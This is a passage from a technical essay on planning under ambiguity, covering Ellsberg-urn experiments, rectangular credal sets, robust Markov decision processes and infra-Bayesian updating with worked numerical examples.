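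Finally, a binding policy is only as good as the credal set the machine had when it adopted the policy. If the machine later observes something that every distribution in the set made very unlikely, its designers would probably want it to reconsider. But a machine that may reconsider whenever it is surprised isn't fully bound, and the designers would need to distinguish evidence that the set is wrong from ordinary news such as "not yellow".

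### Which property people give up

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (2009), Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort tested which of the two properties ambiguity-averse people violate. Their urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green. Ninety people in Mannheim each made four choices and won €4 for every successful bet. Two were Ellsberg's usual choices, between yellow and blue and between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". The other two were the same choices given that the ball wasn't green.

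After that news, the two choices are equivalent because green can no longer win. A consequentialist therefore has to favour the same colour in both, while a dynamically consistent person has to repeat their original choices. Nobody who makes Ellsberg's choices can do both. The experimenters also asked how strongly people preferred each option, and excluded six people who were indifferent in at least one choice. The remaining 84 people behaved as follows.

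| Behaviour | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties | – | 21 | – |
| Consequentialist only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamically consistent only | 6 | – | 0 |
| Neither property | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 46 ambiguity-averse people, 35 satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency, and only 6 did the reverse. Part of the gap comes from the design, because people choosing at random would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But among the people who weren't ambiguity-neutral, 79% satisfied consequentialism, which is above chance, and 12% satisfied dynamic consistency, which is below it. Most of the ambiguity-averse consequentialists (83%) also bet on yellow after the news, as prior-by-prior updating implies, rather than on blue, as maximum-likelihood updating implies.

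One weakness of the experiment is how participants received the information. Each question had its own draw, and for the last two the experimenters kept drawing until they got a ball that wasn't green. So nobody made a bet, learned that one way of winning it had been ruled out, and then had to decide whether to stick to it. People may find it easier to ignore a way of winning that was never really available.

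*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that gave real information to 157 people in Rotterdam. It used a bag of 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers and half had even numbers. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones would win on exactly 67 cards, whatever the proportions, because half the blue cards plus half the yellow cards is half of 134. Choosing red for both would win on 66.

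The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even and let people choose again. The announcement has the same effect as the first toss of Walley's coin. A person with the blue and yellow hedge knows their exact chance of winning until the announcement, which, whether odd or even, leaves them with a bet on a single colour whose share they don't know. Red still has a known chance of 33 in 100. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had chosen a hedge, 17 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan.

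Among all 51 ambiguity-averse people, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The gap would have been wider if 18 of them hadn't chosen red at every stage. These 18 count as satisfying both properties only because they passed up the slightly better hedge at the start. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that red was easier to understand. The mistake cost an average of only five cents.

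Both experiments suggest that when ambiguity-averse people have to give up one property, they usually give up dynamic consistency. This doesn't show that a planner should do the same, especially if the planner can bind itself and the participants couldn't. The Rotterdam participants didn't know that they would hear an announcement and choose again. The 17 who dropped their hedge may have been naive, or they may have been willing to pay not to hear the announcement had they known about it.

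## Rectangular sets and robust dynamic programming

Epstein and Schneider keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting only which credal sets an agent may start with. They leave the maxmin rule and prior-by-prior updating unchanged.

### Recombining beliefs

Suppose an agent will observe $X$, and its payoff then depends on $Y$. Any distribution over the two splits into a distribution over $X$ and, for each value $x$, a conditional distribution over $Y$. A credal set $\mathcal{M}$ is rectangular if taking these parts from different members always produces another member. Grünwald and Halpern define the hull of a set as everything that such recombination can produce:

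$$\langle \mathcal{M} \rangle = \{\, p : p_X \in \mathcal{M}_X \text{ and } p(\cdot \mid x) \in \mathcal{M}\mid x \text{ whenever } p(x) > 0 \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_X$ contains the members' distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{M}\mid x$ contains their conditional distributions given $x$. The set is rectangular when $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{M} \rangle$. The name fits because a point in a rectangle can combine any permitted width with any permitted height.

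Suppose a set has two members, and under both, $X$ is a fair coin toss that has no bearing on $Y$. The chance that $Y = 1$ is 1/3 under one member and 2/3 under the other. Recombination adds a distribution on which the chance is 1/3 after tails and 2/3 after heads, so the hull no longer reflects the agent's certainty that the toss is irrelevant to $Y$.

Epstein and Schneider's 2003 theorem covers closed, convex, rectangular sets in which every distribution gives every possible observation a positive probability. A maxmin agent that updates such a set prior by prior is dynamically consistent, whatever its utilities. Conversely, if an agent satisfies the maxmin axioms at every stage and is dynamically consistent, some rectangular set represents its preferences. Grünwald and Halpern add that the first result holds without convexity.

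The theorem holds because the worst case of a plan $f$ over a rectangular set splits into steps:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p[u(f)] = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_X} \sum_x m(x) \left( \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}\mid x} E_q[u(f) \mid x] \right).$$

Because the set contains every combination of conditional distributions, the worst one can be found separately for each $x$. Improving what the agent does after one observation therefore never makes the whole plan worse, so the agent can work out its best action after each observation before working out its earlier choices.

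Without rectangularity, the right-hand side can be too low. In the earlier prediction problem, for example, calculating backwards gives an expected loss of 1 instead of 1/3 for always predicting 1. The hull of that credal set contains every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, so an agent that adopted it would discard its knowledge that $Y = 1$ has probability 2/3.

### What the urn agent has to forget

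Ellsberg's urn has 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. Let $n$ be the chance that the ball isn't yellow, and $c$ the chance that it is black given that it isn't yellow. Under every distribution in the original set, $n \times c = 1/3$, because exactly a third of the balls are black. Across the set, $n$ and $c$ each range from 1/3 to 1. The hull allows every pair of these values, so the chance of black, $n \times c$, now ranges from 1/9 to 1.

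The figure of 1/9 comes from two incompatible urns. $n$ can be 1/3 only if there are no red balls, and $c$ can be 1/3 only if there are no yellow ones.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value, original set | Value, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $nc$ | 10/3 | 10/9 |
| Red | $n(1 - c)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | $1 - n(1 - c)$ | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Red or yellow | $1 - nc$ | 20/3 | 0 |

With the rectangular set, the agent prefers black to red and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so it no longer shows the Ellsberg pattern. In both cases it plans to bet on black, and it still wants to after learning that the ball is not yellow.

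But the agent became consistent by ignoring the one thing it knew about the urn. It knows that "red or yellow" wins on 60 of the 90 balls, yet it would give up that bet for any sure gain, however small.

If the agent instead first learns whether the ball is black, the original set is already rectangular, because the chance of black is always 1/3 and the chance of red among the other balls can be anything from 0 to 1. This agent makes Ellsberg's choices and is dynamically consistent. So whether a set is rectangular depends on the order of observations, which is awkward for a planner that chooses what to measure first.

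An agent can also enlarge its set without meaning to. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) studies statistical problems in which all the distributions agree on how likely each dataset is. In these problems, updating prior by prior and then taking the worst case amounts to planning in advance with the hull.

Lim's example is a decision about whether to approve a policy. In the population that researchers studied, the effect is −2 or 2 with equal chances. In the target population, it is within 1 of that, and the decision maker believes it is zero on average. Always approving therefore has an expected gain of exactly zero. Now suppose a study will indicate whether the effect in the studied population is harmful or beneficial, and is right 75% of the time. If it indicates harm, the worst case is an effect of size 3 in the target population, and the expected gain from approving is

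$$0.75 \times (-3) + 0.25 \times 3 = -1.5.$$

If the study indicates benefit, the worst case is an effect of size 1, and the expected gain is 0.5. The two results are equally likely, so always approving now has a value of −0.5. For a study that is right with probability $p$, the value is $-(2p - 1)$, so a more accurate study makes the policy look worse. The calculation assumes large effects after bad news and small ones after good news, and no single distribution in the original set fits both assumptions.

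Lim proves that this is impossible if and only if the decision maker's set results from choosing a distribution for each group of parameter values that the data can't tell apart, independently of the other groups, and averaging these distributions with fixed weights. In the example, the belief that the average effect is zero makes the choice for one group depend on the choice for the other. Without that belief, the hull would add no new beliefs about the effect. Lim concludes that taking the worst case after updating is justified only when this condition holds, and otherwise prefers the plan made in advance. That seems right for anyone who regards the original set as a considered statement of what they know.

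### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangular sets have a practical advantage in planning over many steps. In a robust Markov decision process, each transition probability is known only to lie in a set. The usual version has a set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of distributions over the next state for each state $s$ and action $a$, and nature's choice for one pair doesn't limit its choice for another. Researchers call this (s,a)-rectangularity. Such sets arise naturally when designers estimate each transition from data with a margin of error.

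Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim with Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to plan with these sets. The value $v(s)$ of being in state $s$ satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \right],$$

where $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. A planner can start with any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$.

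Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel, and there is no discounting. At the depot, it can hand the parcel to a van, which is worth 4.5 for certain, or fly to a rooftop halfway to the customer. It reaches the rooftop with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Otherwise it returns to the depot and delivers late, which is worth 2. From the rooftop, it can leave the parcel with a neighbour, which is worth 5, or fly on to the customer. This second flight succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and is worth 10 if it does and 0 if it fails.

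The planner starts at the rooftop. Flying on is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 at worst, which beats 5, so the rooftop has a value of 6. At the depot, flying is worth

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8,$$

which beats the van's 4.5. The drone therefore plans to fly both legs. The worst case of the whole plan is 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, which is also 4.8. If the drone replans on the rooftop, it makes the same choice.

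Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if a set built from data has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its computed worst case.

Grand-Clément proves that when a rectangular set is closed and convex, some policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as any policy that uses memory. The planner therefore gains nothing by learning from experience and can treat its hundredth visit to a state like its first.

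That is a real loss if the unknown probabilities are fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory is to toss a coin each time, which is worth 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see the result and choose correctly from then on, which is worth 4.29. But if the set also allows every probability in between, each action might lead to the reward half the time, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

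Making a credal set convex was harmless when it meant mixing distributions over everything that might happen. Here it means mixing the probabilities at each step, which adds a model in which the result of the first try gives no information about the next.

### Shared causes

Many unknown quantities affect several states at once. A robot's grip on ice, for instance, is the same in every icy corridor. A set of transition probabilities that respects such a link is not rectangular across states, and the robust Bellman equation can then give the wrong answer. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed set, the equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set's convex hull is rectangular across states.

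Other methods face a computational barrier, because even finding the worst case of one fixed policy over a general convex set is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and co-authors, uses the problem of deciding whether a traveller can follow one-way roads through a set of cities, visiting each city once before returning home. Suppose the traveller earns 1 on every visit home and takes each road with some probability. The probabilities on the roads out of each city add up to 1, as do those on the roads into it. The worst case is the choice of probabilities that makes visits home as rare as possible. With $n$ cities, the lowest possible rate is one visit every $n$ steps, which can be achieved only if the tour exists. A fast method for computing the worst case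 would therefore also solve the traveller's problem quickly. The constraint on incoming roads makes the set non-rectangular, because the probabilities chosen at one city restrict those that can be chosen at others.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two world models. Grand-Clément reports that maximising the average of a policy's values under two models is also NP-hard, so the difficulty isn't specific to pessimism.

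Some recent work looks for sets that keep the links and still allow fast computation. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total deviation from a reference model, measured by $L_p$ norms, a standard family of distances. A single error budget covers the whole problem, so a large error in one state leaves less for the others. Such a set breaks down into infinitely many rectangular ones, which they use to derive what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating policies with non-rectangular sets. In their experiments, these algorithms did much better than brute force. But evaluating a policy is only part of planning, and a fixed budget for total error doesn't describe every kind of link. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) finds that shared parameters cause the same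 problems for agents concerned with long-run average reward. Bellman-type equations typically fail, and the best policy may need memory.

### A dented blade or shifting wind

Whether a rectangular set is too cautious depends on what causes the uncertainty. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) compare two drones. One has a dented propeller blade, which makes it drift with an unknown but fixed probability. This uncertainty is static because nature chooses the probabilities once. The other drone flies in wind that changes from moment to moment, so nature can choose the probabilities again at every step, which is called dynamic uncertainty.

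Suppose a drone drifts left with a probability $d$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and has two deliveries to make, each worth 10. The first succeeds only if the drone drifts left, and the second only if it doesn't. If the cause is a dented blade, the expected total is

$$10d + 10(1 - d) = 10,$$

whatever $d$ is. If the cause is wind, $d$ could be 0.3 on the first flight and 0.7 on the second, so the worst case is 3 + 3 = 6. The robust Bellman equation gives 6 in both cases, because it takes the worst value of $d$ separately for each flight. Offered a van worth 8, a planner that used the equation would choose the van. That is the right choice in the wind, but with a dented blade it gives up 2 units for nothing.

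If each flight had its own unknown probability, the blade and the wind would give the same worst case. Iyengar proved that static and dynamic uncertainty lead to the same optimal value in every (s,a)-rectangular robust Markov decision process with discounting or a fixed number of steps. The agent doesn't need memory, so it behaves the same way each time it returns to a state. Nature's worst choice on the first visit is therefore still the worst on later visits, and letting nature change it makes no difference.

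### When the agent can't see the state

Iyengar's result requires the agent to know which state it is in. Bovy and colleagues show that it can fail when the agent has only partial information, even if the set is rectangular. In one of their examples, the agent sees one of two signals, say an amber or a blue light, each half the time. It then chooses action $a$ or $b$. There are two hidden states:

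- In state 1, $a$ pays 200 with probability $p$, and otherwise $b$ pays 100.
- In state 2, $b$ pays 200 with probability $q$, and otherwise $a$ pays 100.

The other action pays nothing in each case. A blue light means the state is 2. An amber light means the state is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. $p$ and $q$ can each be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and neither restricts the other.

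After an amber light, the agent should choose $a$ with probability 1/3, because the effect of $p$ on its expected payoff then cancels out. Amber lights contribute $31.67 + 5q$ to the expected total. If the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.7 after a blue light, blue lights contribute $35 - 5q$. The sum is 66.67 whatever $q$ is, so the agent is perfectly hedged as long as $q$ is fixed.

Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can set $q$ to 0.1 after an amber light and 0.9 after a blue one. The same policy is then worth only 32.17 + 30.5 = 62.67. The agent does better by choosing $a$ two thirds of the time after a blue light, which makes the blue-light part worth 33.33 for any $q$ and raises the total to 65.5, the most it can guarantee. Nature gains from changing its choice here because the hidden state 2 can occur with either light, and the agent behaves differently in that state depending on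 which light it saw.

The difference between 66.67 and 65.5 is small, but much more can depend on who moves first. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, action $a$ pays 300 with probability $p$ and action $b$ pays 300 with probability $1 - p$, where $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sets $p$ after seeing the action, it picks 0.1 against $a$ and 0.9 against $b$, so the agent expects 30 either way. If nature has to set $p$ first, the agent can toss a fair coin between the actions and expect 150. This is the dispute over Raiffa's coin again, and it does not depend on hidden states, because the agent sees everything here except nature's choice.

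A designer can fix the order of moves unintentionally by choosing the form of the set. Grand-Clément connects (s,a)-rectangular sets to an opponent that sees the state and the action before it chooses. A set that is rectangular only across states can link the actions within a state, and corresponds to an opponent that sees the state but not the action. Against that opponent, the agent may need to randomise. A designer who estimates the success rates of $a$ and $b$ separately, and gives each its own range from 0.1 to 0.9, has therefore built a planner that assigns no value to tossing a coin between them.

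### What a designer has to specify

A credal set therefore doesn't fully describe a planner's uncertainty. The designer also has to specify what the planner will observe and in what order, whether the unknown probabilities can change, and whether they can respond to the planner's actions. The answers may differ between parts of one problem. Bovy and colleagues imagine a city deciding where to put monitors to catch drones in no-fly zones. The chance of detection can change while the city tries out sites, but stays fixed once it has chosen them.

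Published methods often leave these assumptions implicit. Bovy and colleagues classified six papers on robust planning with hidden states. Four had algorithms for probabilities that can change at every step and respond to the agent's action, and two for probabilities that nature fixes in advance. In one of the four, Soroush Saghafian defined the problem as having a single fixed but unknown model, so his algorithm guarded against a stronger opponent than the one he had defined.

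That kind of mismatch is at least safe, because a rectangular hull contains the original set. A policy's worst case over the hull is never better than over the original set, so any guarantee computed with the hull still holds. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a planner that assumes a dented blade when the real cause is wind will expect 10 from two flights that may be worth only 6.

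## Updating that keeps account of branches not taken

A rectangular credal set makes a maxmin agent consistent by changing its initial beliefs. The urn agent, for example, had to discard the information that exactly 60 of the 90 balls are red or yellow. An agent can also become consistent by keeping its credal set and replacing prior-by-prior updating. Its later choices then depend on what its plan would have earned on branches that the evidence has ruled out, so it gives up consequentialism.

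### Filling in the excluded branch

A maxmin agent's advance preference between two options can depend on the outcomes they share outside an event $E$, so its original preferences don't settle what it should prefer given $E$. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, dealt with this by choosing the shared outcomes once and for all. As Pires (2002) describes their method in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, the theorist picks an act $h$. Given $E$, the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when, in advance, it prefers "$f$ on $E$ and $h$ elsewhere" to "$g$ on $E$ and $h$ elsewhere".

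Suppose the urn agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If $h$ pays nothing on yellow, the agent compares the original bets on black and red, and bets on black. If $h$ pays 10 on yellow, it compares "black or yellow" with "red or yellow", and bets on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured an $h$ that always pays the best prize. The agent then treats $E$ as a disappointment, because it assumes it would have had the best possible outcome if $E$ had not occurred. Pires notes that this pessimistic choice of $h$ corresponds to maximum-likelihood updating, which also leads the urn agent to bet on red.

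A fixed $h$ preserves consequentialism, so it can't protect every plan. If $h$ pays 10 on yellow, the agent bets on red even when yellow actually pays nothing and it had planned to bet on black. The natural remedy is to let $h$ be what the agent's own plan yields outside $E$, a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler adopted in 1992. Every later comparison is then the original comparison between two complete plans, so the agent still prefers the plan it first judged best.

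But the resulting preferences may not fit any credal set. Suppose a yellow ball pays 2. In advance, the agent would rather win 2 on red than 3 on black, because the first plan pays 2 on exactly 60 balls and is worth 4/3, while the second is worth only 1 if the urn has no yellow balls. If the prizes on red and black double while yellow still pays 2, the agent prefers black, because winning 6 on black is worth at least 2, while winning 4 on red is worth only 4/3 if the urn has no red balls. If the agent had an ordinary credal set for black and red alone, doubling both prizes would double both values and leave its preference unchanged.

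Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, generalize this result by proving that no rule that always leaves the agent with an ordinary credal set can preserve its original ranking of all the available plans that agree outside the event. One can therefore keep credal sets and require less consistency, or preserve the whole ranking and use a richer representation of the agent's uncertainty.

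### Discarding distributions to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff ask for less. They require only that the plan the agent chose remain at least as good as every other available plan that agrees with it outside the event. The version of their rule that discards the fewest distributions works as follows:

1. Find the distributions in the credal set under which the chosen plan is best among those plans.
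2. Find the lowest expected utility that the chosen plan has, given the event, under any of these distributions.
3. Keep every distribution in the original set under which the chosen plan does at least that well given the event, and condition it by Bayes' rule.

If a yellow ball pays 10, the agent plans to bet on red. Once yellow is ruled out, red is at least as good a bet as black if the urn has at least as many red balls as black ones. The agent therefore discards every distribution with fewer than 30 red balls on average, which leaves the chance of red between 1/2 and 2/3. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black and discards every distribution with more than 30 red balls on average, which leaves the chance of red between 0 and 1/2. It can follow its plan in both cases.

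Hanany and Klibanoff use a third option to show that the agent needs different beliefs in the two cases. With only the two bets, an agent that put the chance of red at exactly 1/2 could also have followed both plans. Suppose the agent can also take a sure 6 if the ball isn't yellow. In advance, it still plans to bet on red if yellow pays 10 (20/3 against 6), and on black if yellow pays nothing (10/3 against 2). To turn down the 6 later, it has to put the chance of red at 0.6 or more in the first case and the chance of black at 0.6 or more in the second. The agent has heard the same news in both cases, but no single belief meets both conditions.

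The sure 6 also changes which distributions the agent discards, but not the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any consistent rule of this kind must sometimes depend on the other options on the menu. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need this dependence, because Bayes' rule is consistent for every menu. A maxmin agent doesn't need it either if its set of distributions is rectangular for the event and its complement. In that case, the version of the rule above discards nothing and gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating.

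### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the whole ranking. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this theory for agents whose hypotheses may all leave out the true environment, and Aryal and colleagues give a version of its update rule for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the agent's set is a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, multiplied by a scale $\lambda \ge 0$, together with an offset $b \ge 0$. If $f$ gives the return from each history, on a scale from 0 to 1, the member's value for $f$ is

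$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the agent goes by the lowest value in the set. At the start, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, so the set is an ordinary credal set.

Suppose the agent makes an observation $L$, and let $g$ be the return that its plan yields on the histories $L$ rules out. The update has three steps:

1. For each member, delete the probability on the excluded histories, without scaling up what is left.
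2. Add the expected return from the excluded histories to the member's offset.
3. Renormalize the whole set. Subtract one number from every offset, then divide every measure and offset by another number, choosing the two so that a return of 0 on the remaining histories has a lowest value of 0 and a return of 1 has a lowest value of 1.

If $1_L$ equals 1 on the histories that agree with $L$ and 0 on the others, the first two steps are

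$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \left(\lambda\mu\,1_L,\;\; b + \lambda E_\mu[(1 - 1_L)\,g]\right).$$

After these two steps, an option has the same value under each member as the complete plan containing it had in advance. The third step shifts and scales all the values in the same way, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem shows what the offset does. $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3, the agent doesn't know how $Y$ is related to $X$, and its plan is to predict 1 whatever $X$ is. A correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The credal set has four corners, and the worst case for any option is at one of them. After the agent sees $X = 0$, the first two steps give the following values.

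| Distribution | Probability left on $Y = 1$ | Probability left on $Y = 0$ | Offset | Predict 1 | Toss a coin | Predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = 1$ exactly when $X = 0$ | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $Y = 1$ exactly when $X = 1$ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| $X$ is always 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $X$ is always 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

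Predicting 1 has the best worst case, so the original plan stands. By symmetry, it also stands if the agent sees $X = 1$.

The distribution in the second row makes an agent abandon the plan under prior-by-prior updating. Under this distribution, $Y$ is certain to be 0 given $X = 0$, so predicting 1 looks worthless. But the plan would always have been right after $X = 1$, which had probability 2/3 under the same distribution, and the offset keeps that 2/3 in the calculation.

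The lowest value is 0 if the return after $X = 0$ is 0, and 2/3 if that return is 1. Renormalizing therefore divides by 2/3, which turns the three worst cases into 1, 1/2 and 0. These are the values they would have for an agent certain that $Y = 1$, but this agent has no evidence to justify that certainty. The value of 1 means only that a guarantee of being right after $X = 0$ would not improve the plan's worst case, because all of the plan's mistakes might come after $X = 1$. A renormalized value is therefore a poor guide to how likely the agent is to succeed.

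With a single distribution $p$, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. There is only one offset, which adds the same amount to every option, so the subtraction removes it. Dividing by $p(L)$ rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, as ordinary conditioning does. Aryal and colleagues add that the update also reduces to Bayes' rule for a weighted average of single distributions. If the set has more than one distribution, the offsets may differ, and then subtracting one number can't remove them all.

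### The charge of honouring sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences lets sunk costs affect its choices. In their example, a yellow ball pays 10 if the agent first pays a cost $S$, and nothing otherwise. The agent then hears whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, bets on black or red. The table gives each plan's maxmin value in advance, net of the cost.

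| Plan | $S = 3$ | $S = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, then bet on red | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Invest, then bet on black | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Don't invest, then bet on black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Don't invest, then bet on red | 0 | 0 |

If investing costs 3, the agent invests and later bets on red, but if it costs more than 10/3, the agent doesn't invest and later bets on black. In both cases, once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it has the same information and the same two bets. The only difference is the 3 it may already have spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics courses teach students to ignore sunk costs, and they think a rational agent should be embarrassed not to.

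However, the cost itself doesn't change the bet. Subtracting 3 from every outcome leaves a maxmin agent's ranking unchanged, so an agent that paid 3 and got nothing for it would still bet on black. An agent promised 10 on yellow for free would bet on red. The choice depends on what the money bought, a hedge against the urn having few red balls, so the agent isn't making the familiar mistake of continuing with a bad project because it has already spent money on it.

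The objection then applies to the payoff on yellow, which is now as irrelevant to the agent's prospects as the cost. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask why a state that can no longer occur should affect the decision. They also ask how the agent can justify discarding some distributions if it has invested but keeping them if it hasn't, when its set expressed its uncertainty about the urn. In their view, the agent should change its beliefs because of new facts, not payoffs.

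The second question is awkward for Hanany and Klibanoff, because their agent's opinion about the number of red balls depends on how much it would have won from a ball that nobody drew. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this, at least before renormalization. If a distribution originally gave red probability $r$, the update leaves it with weight 1/3 on black and $r$ on red, whether or not the agent invested. Ignoring the cost, only the offset differs. It is $10(2/3 - r)$ if yellow would have paid 10, and 0 if yellow would have paid nothing. So the rule counts the lost hedge as a payoff but not as evidence about the urn. But the agent's bets are the same under both rules, so the first question applies to both.

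Hanany and Klibanoff answer that nobody can carry out Ellsberg's choices in the staged urn without giving up consequentialism. Consistency also ensures that the agent never assigns negative value to information, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves demand.

Siniscalchi replies that dependence on context is the whole purpose of such rules, so the complaint expresses a preference for consequentialism and doesn't expose a contradiction. But he is troubled that an agent that receives the same information in two problems may perceive ambiguity differently in each. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies more broadly that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main arguments don't apply to several newer models of ambiguity. That reply does little to defend the maxmin rule, which produces all the numbers in the table.

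Siniscalchi's reply shows that the behaviour is coherent, but gives no reason to want it. One reason is that the agent would do worse if it ignored yellow. If it knew that it would bet on black after investing, it would not invest at a cost of 3, and would choose a plan worth 3.33 when one worth 3.67 was available. The loss here is only 0.33, but it would be 3.33 if the investment were free.

### Carrying out a policy chosen once

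The sunk-cost objection assumes that the agent decides again after learning that the ball isn't yellow. A machine that computes a policy at the start and then carries it out decides only once. It compares the four plans while it can still avoid the cost and the ball could still be yellow, so both facts are relevant to its choice. Two copies of the machine that face costs of 3 and 4 will bet differently later because they solved different problems. To make them bet alike, the designers would have to prevent one of them from choosing its best plan.

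So the charge matters to anyone who has to check the machine's behaviour, but it hardly affects the machine's reasoning. To tell whether betting on red is correct, an inspector needs a record of what yellow would have paid, as well as the current information and the remaining bets.

It is less clear why such a machine would need an update rule at all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives no advice beyond making the best plan and sticking to it. They also find the rule circular, because the agent needs to know the best act to determine the beliefs that are supposed to identify it. Both complaints seem fair for a machine that has stored its complete policy. An update would be more useful to a machine that had decided what to do on the other branches but left some details of the current one for later. The offsets would let it fill in those details consistently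 with the original plan.

This works only if the agent is right about what it would have done in the branches not taken. Suppose that after $X = 0$ in the prediction problem, the agent is unexpectedly offered a sure 0.9 in place of its prediction. If it assumes that it would still have predicted 1 after $X = 1$, accepting has a worst case of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 before renormalization, because $Y$ might be 1 exactly when $X$ is 0. Predicting 1 has a worst case of 2/3, so the agent refuses. It would refuse the same offer after $X = 1$ for the same reason, yet a policy of accepting in both cases guarantees 0.9. If the agent had foreseen the offers, it would have planned to accept both, and would then have accepted under the infra-Bayesian update. The update keeps the agent consistent with the plan it made, which may be a poor one for a situation it didn't foresee.

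### Memory and computation

The set of scaled distributions and offsets is usually infinite, but a machine doesn't have to store all of it. Aryal and colleagues note that the first two steps of the update are linear, so they never create new corners. If a set starts with four corners, the machine never needs to store more than four members. It can also drop members that are never the worst for any option. After $X = 0$ in the prediction problem, it needs only the first row of the table, because no option with a return between 0 and 1 has a lower value in another row.

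For each stored distribution, the machine keeps one number that summarises all the excluded branches, so it doesn't have to remember them separately. Computing these numbers is harder, because the machine needs the expected return of its plan on every excluded branch under every stored distribution, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of observations. A Bayesian agent, or a maxmin agent with a rectangular set, can skip this computation.

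The number of corners can also be a problem. If a model has 20 unknown but fixed probabilities, each with its own range, the set can have up to $2^{20}$ corners, more than a million. Aryal and colleagues' implementation covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, where both numbers can stay small.

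## How the choice depends on where the set is drawn

Each of these update rules starts from a credal set that someone has already chosen. The maxmin rule doesn't specify how to choose it, and a small change to the set can change the plan.

### A model is either in or out

Suppose a planner has two world models. Plan A yields 10 under the first model and 8 under the second, while plan B yields 6 under both. The maxmin planner picks A, whose worst case is 8. Then an engineer adds a third model, under which A yields 5 and B still yields 6. A's worst case drops to 5, so the planner switches to B. It would switch even if the engineer thought the third model had one chance in a million of being right.

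A Bayesian who weighs the first two models equally and gives the third a weight of $w$ values A at

$$9(1 - w) + 5w = 9 - 4w,$$

which is more than 6 unless $w$ is at least 3/4. The Bayesian therefore abandons A only if the third model is much more likely than the other two put together.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely the third model is, but adding this model doesn't change its choice. A falls short of the best option by only 1 under the third model, while B falls short by 4 under the first, so the regret-minimising planner keeps A. If A yielded 1 under the third model instead of 5, it would fall short by 5 and the planner would switch to B.

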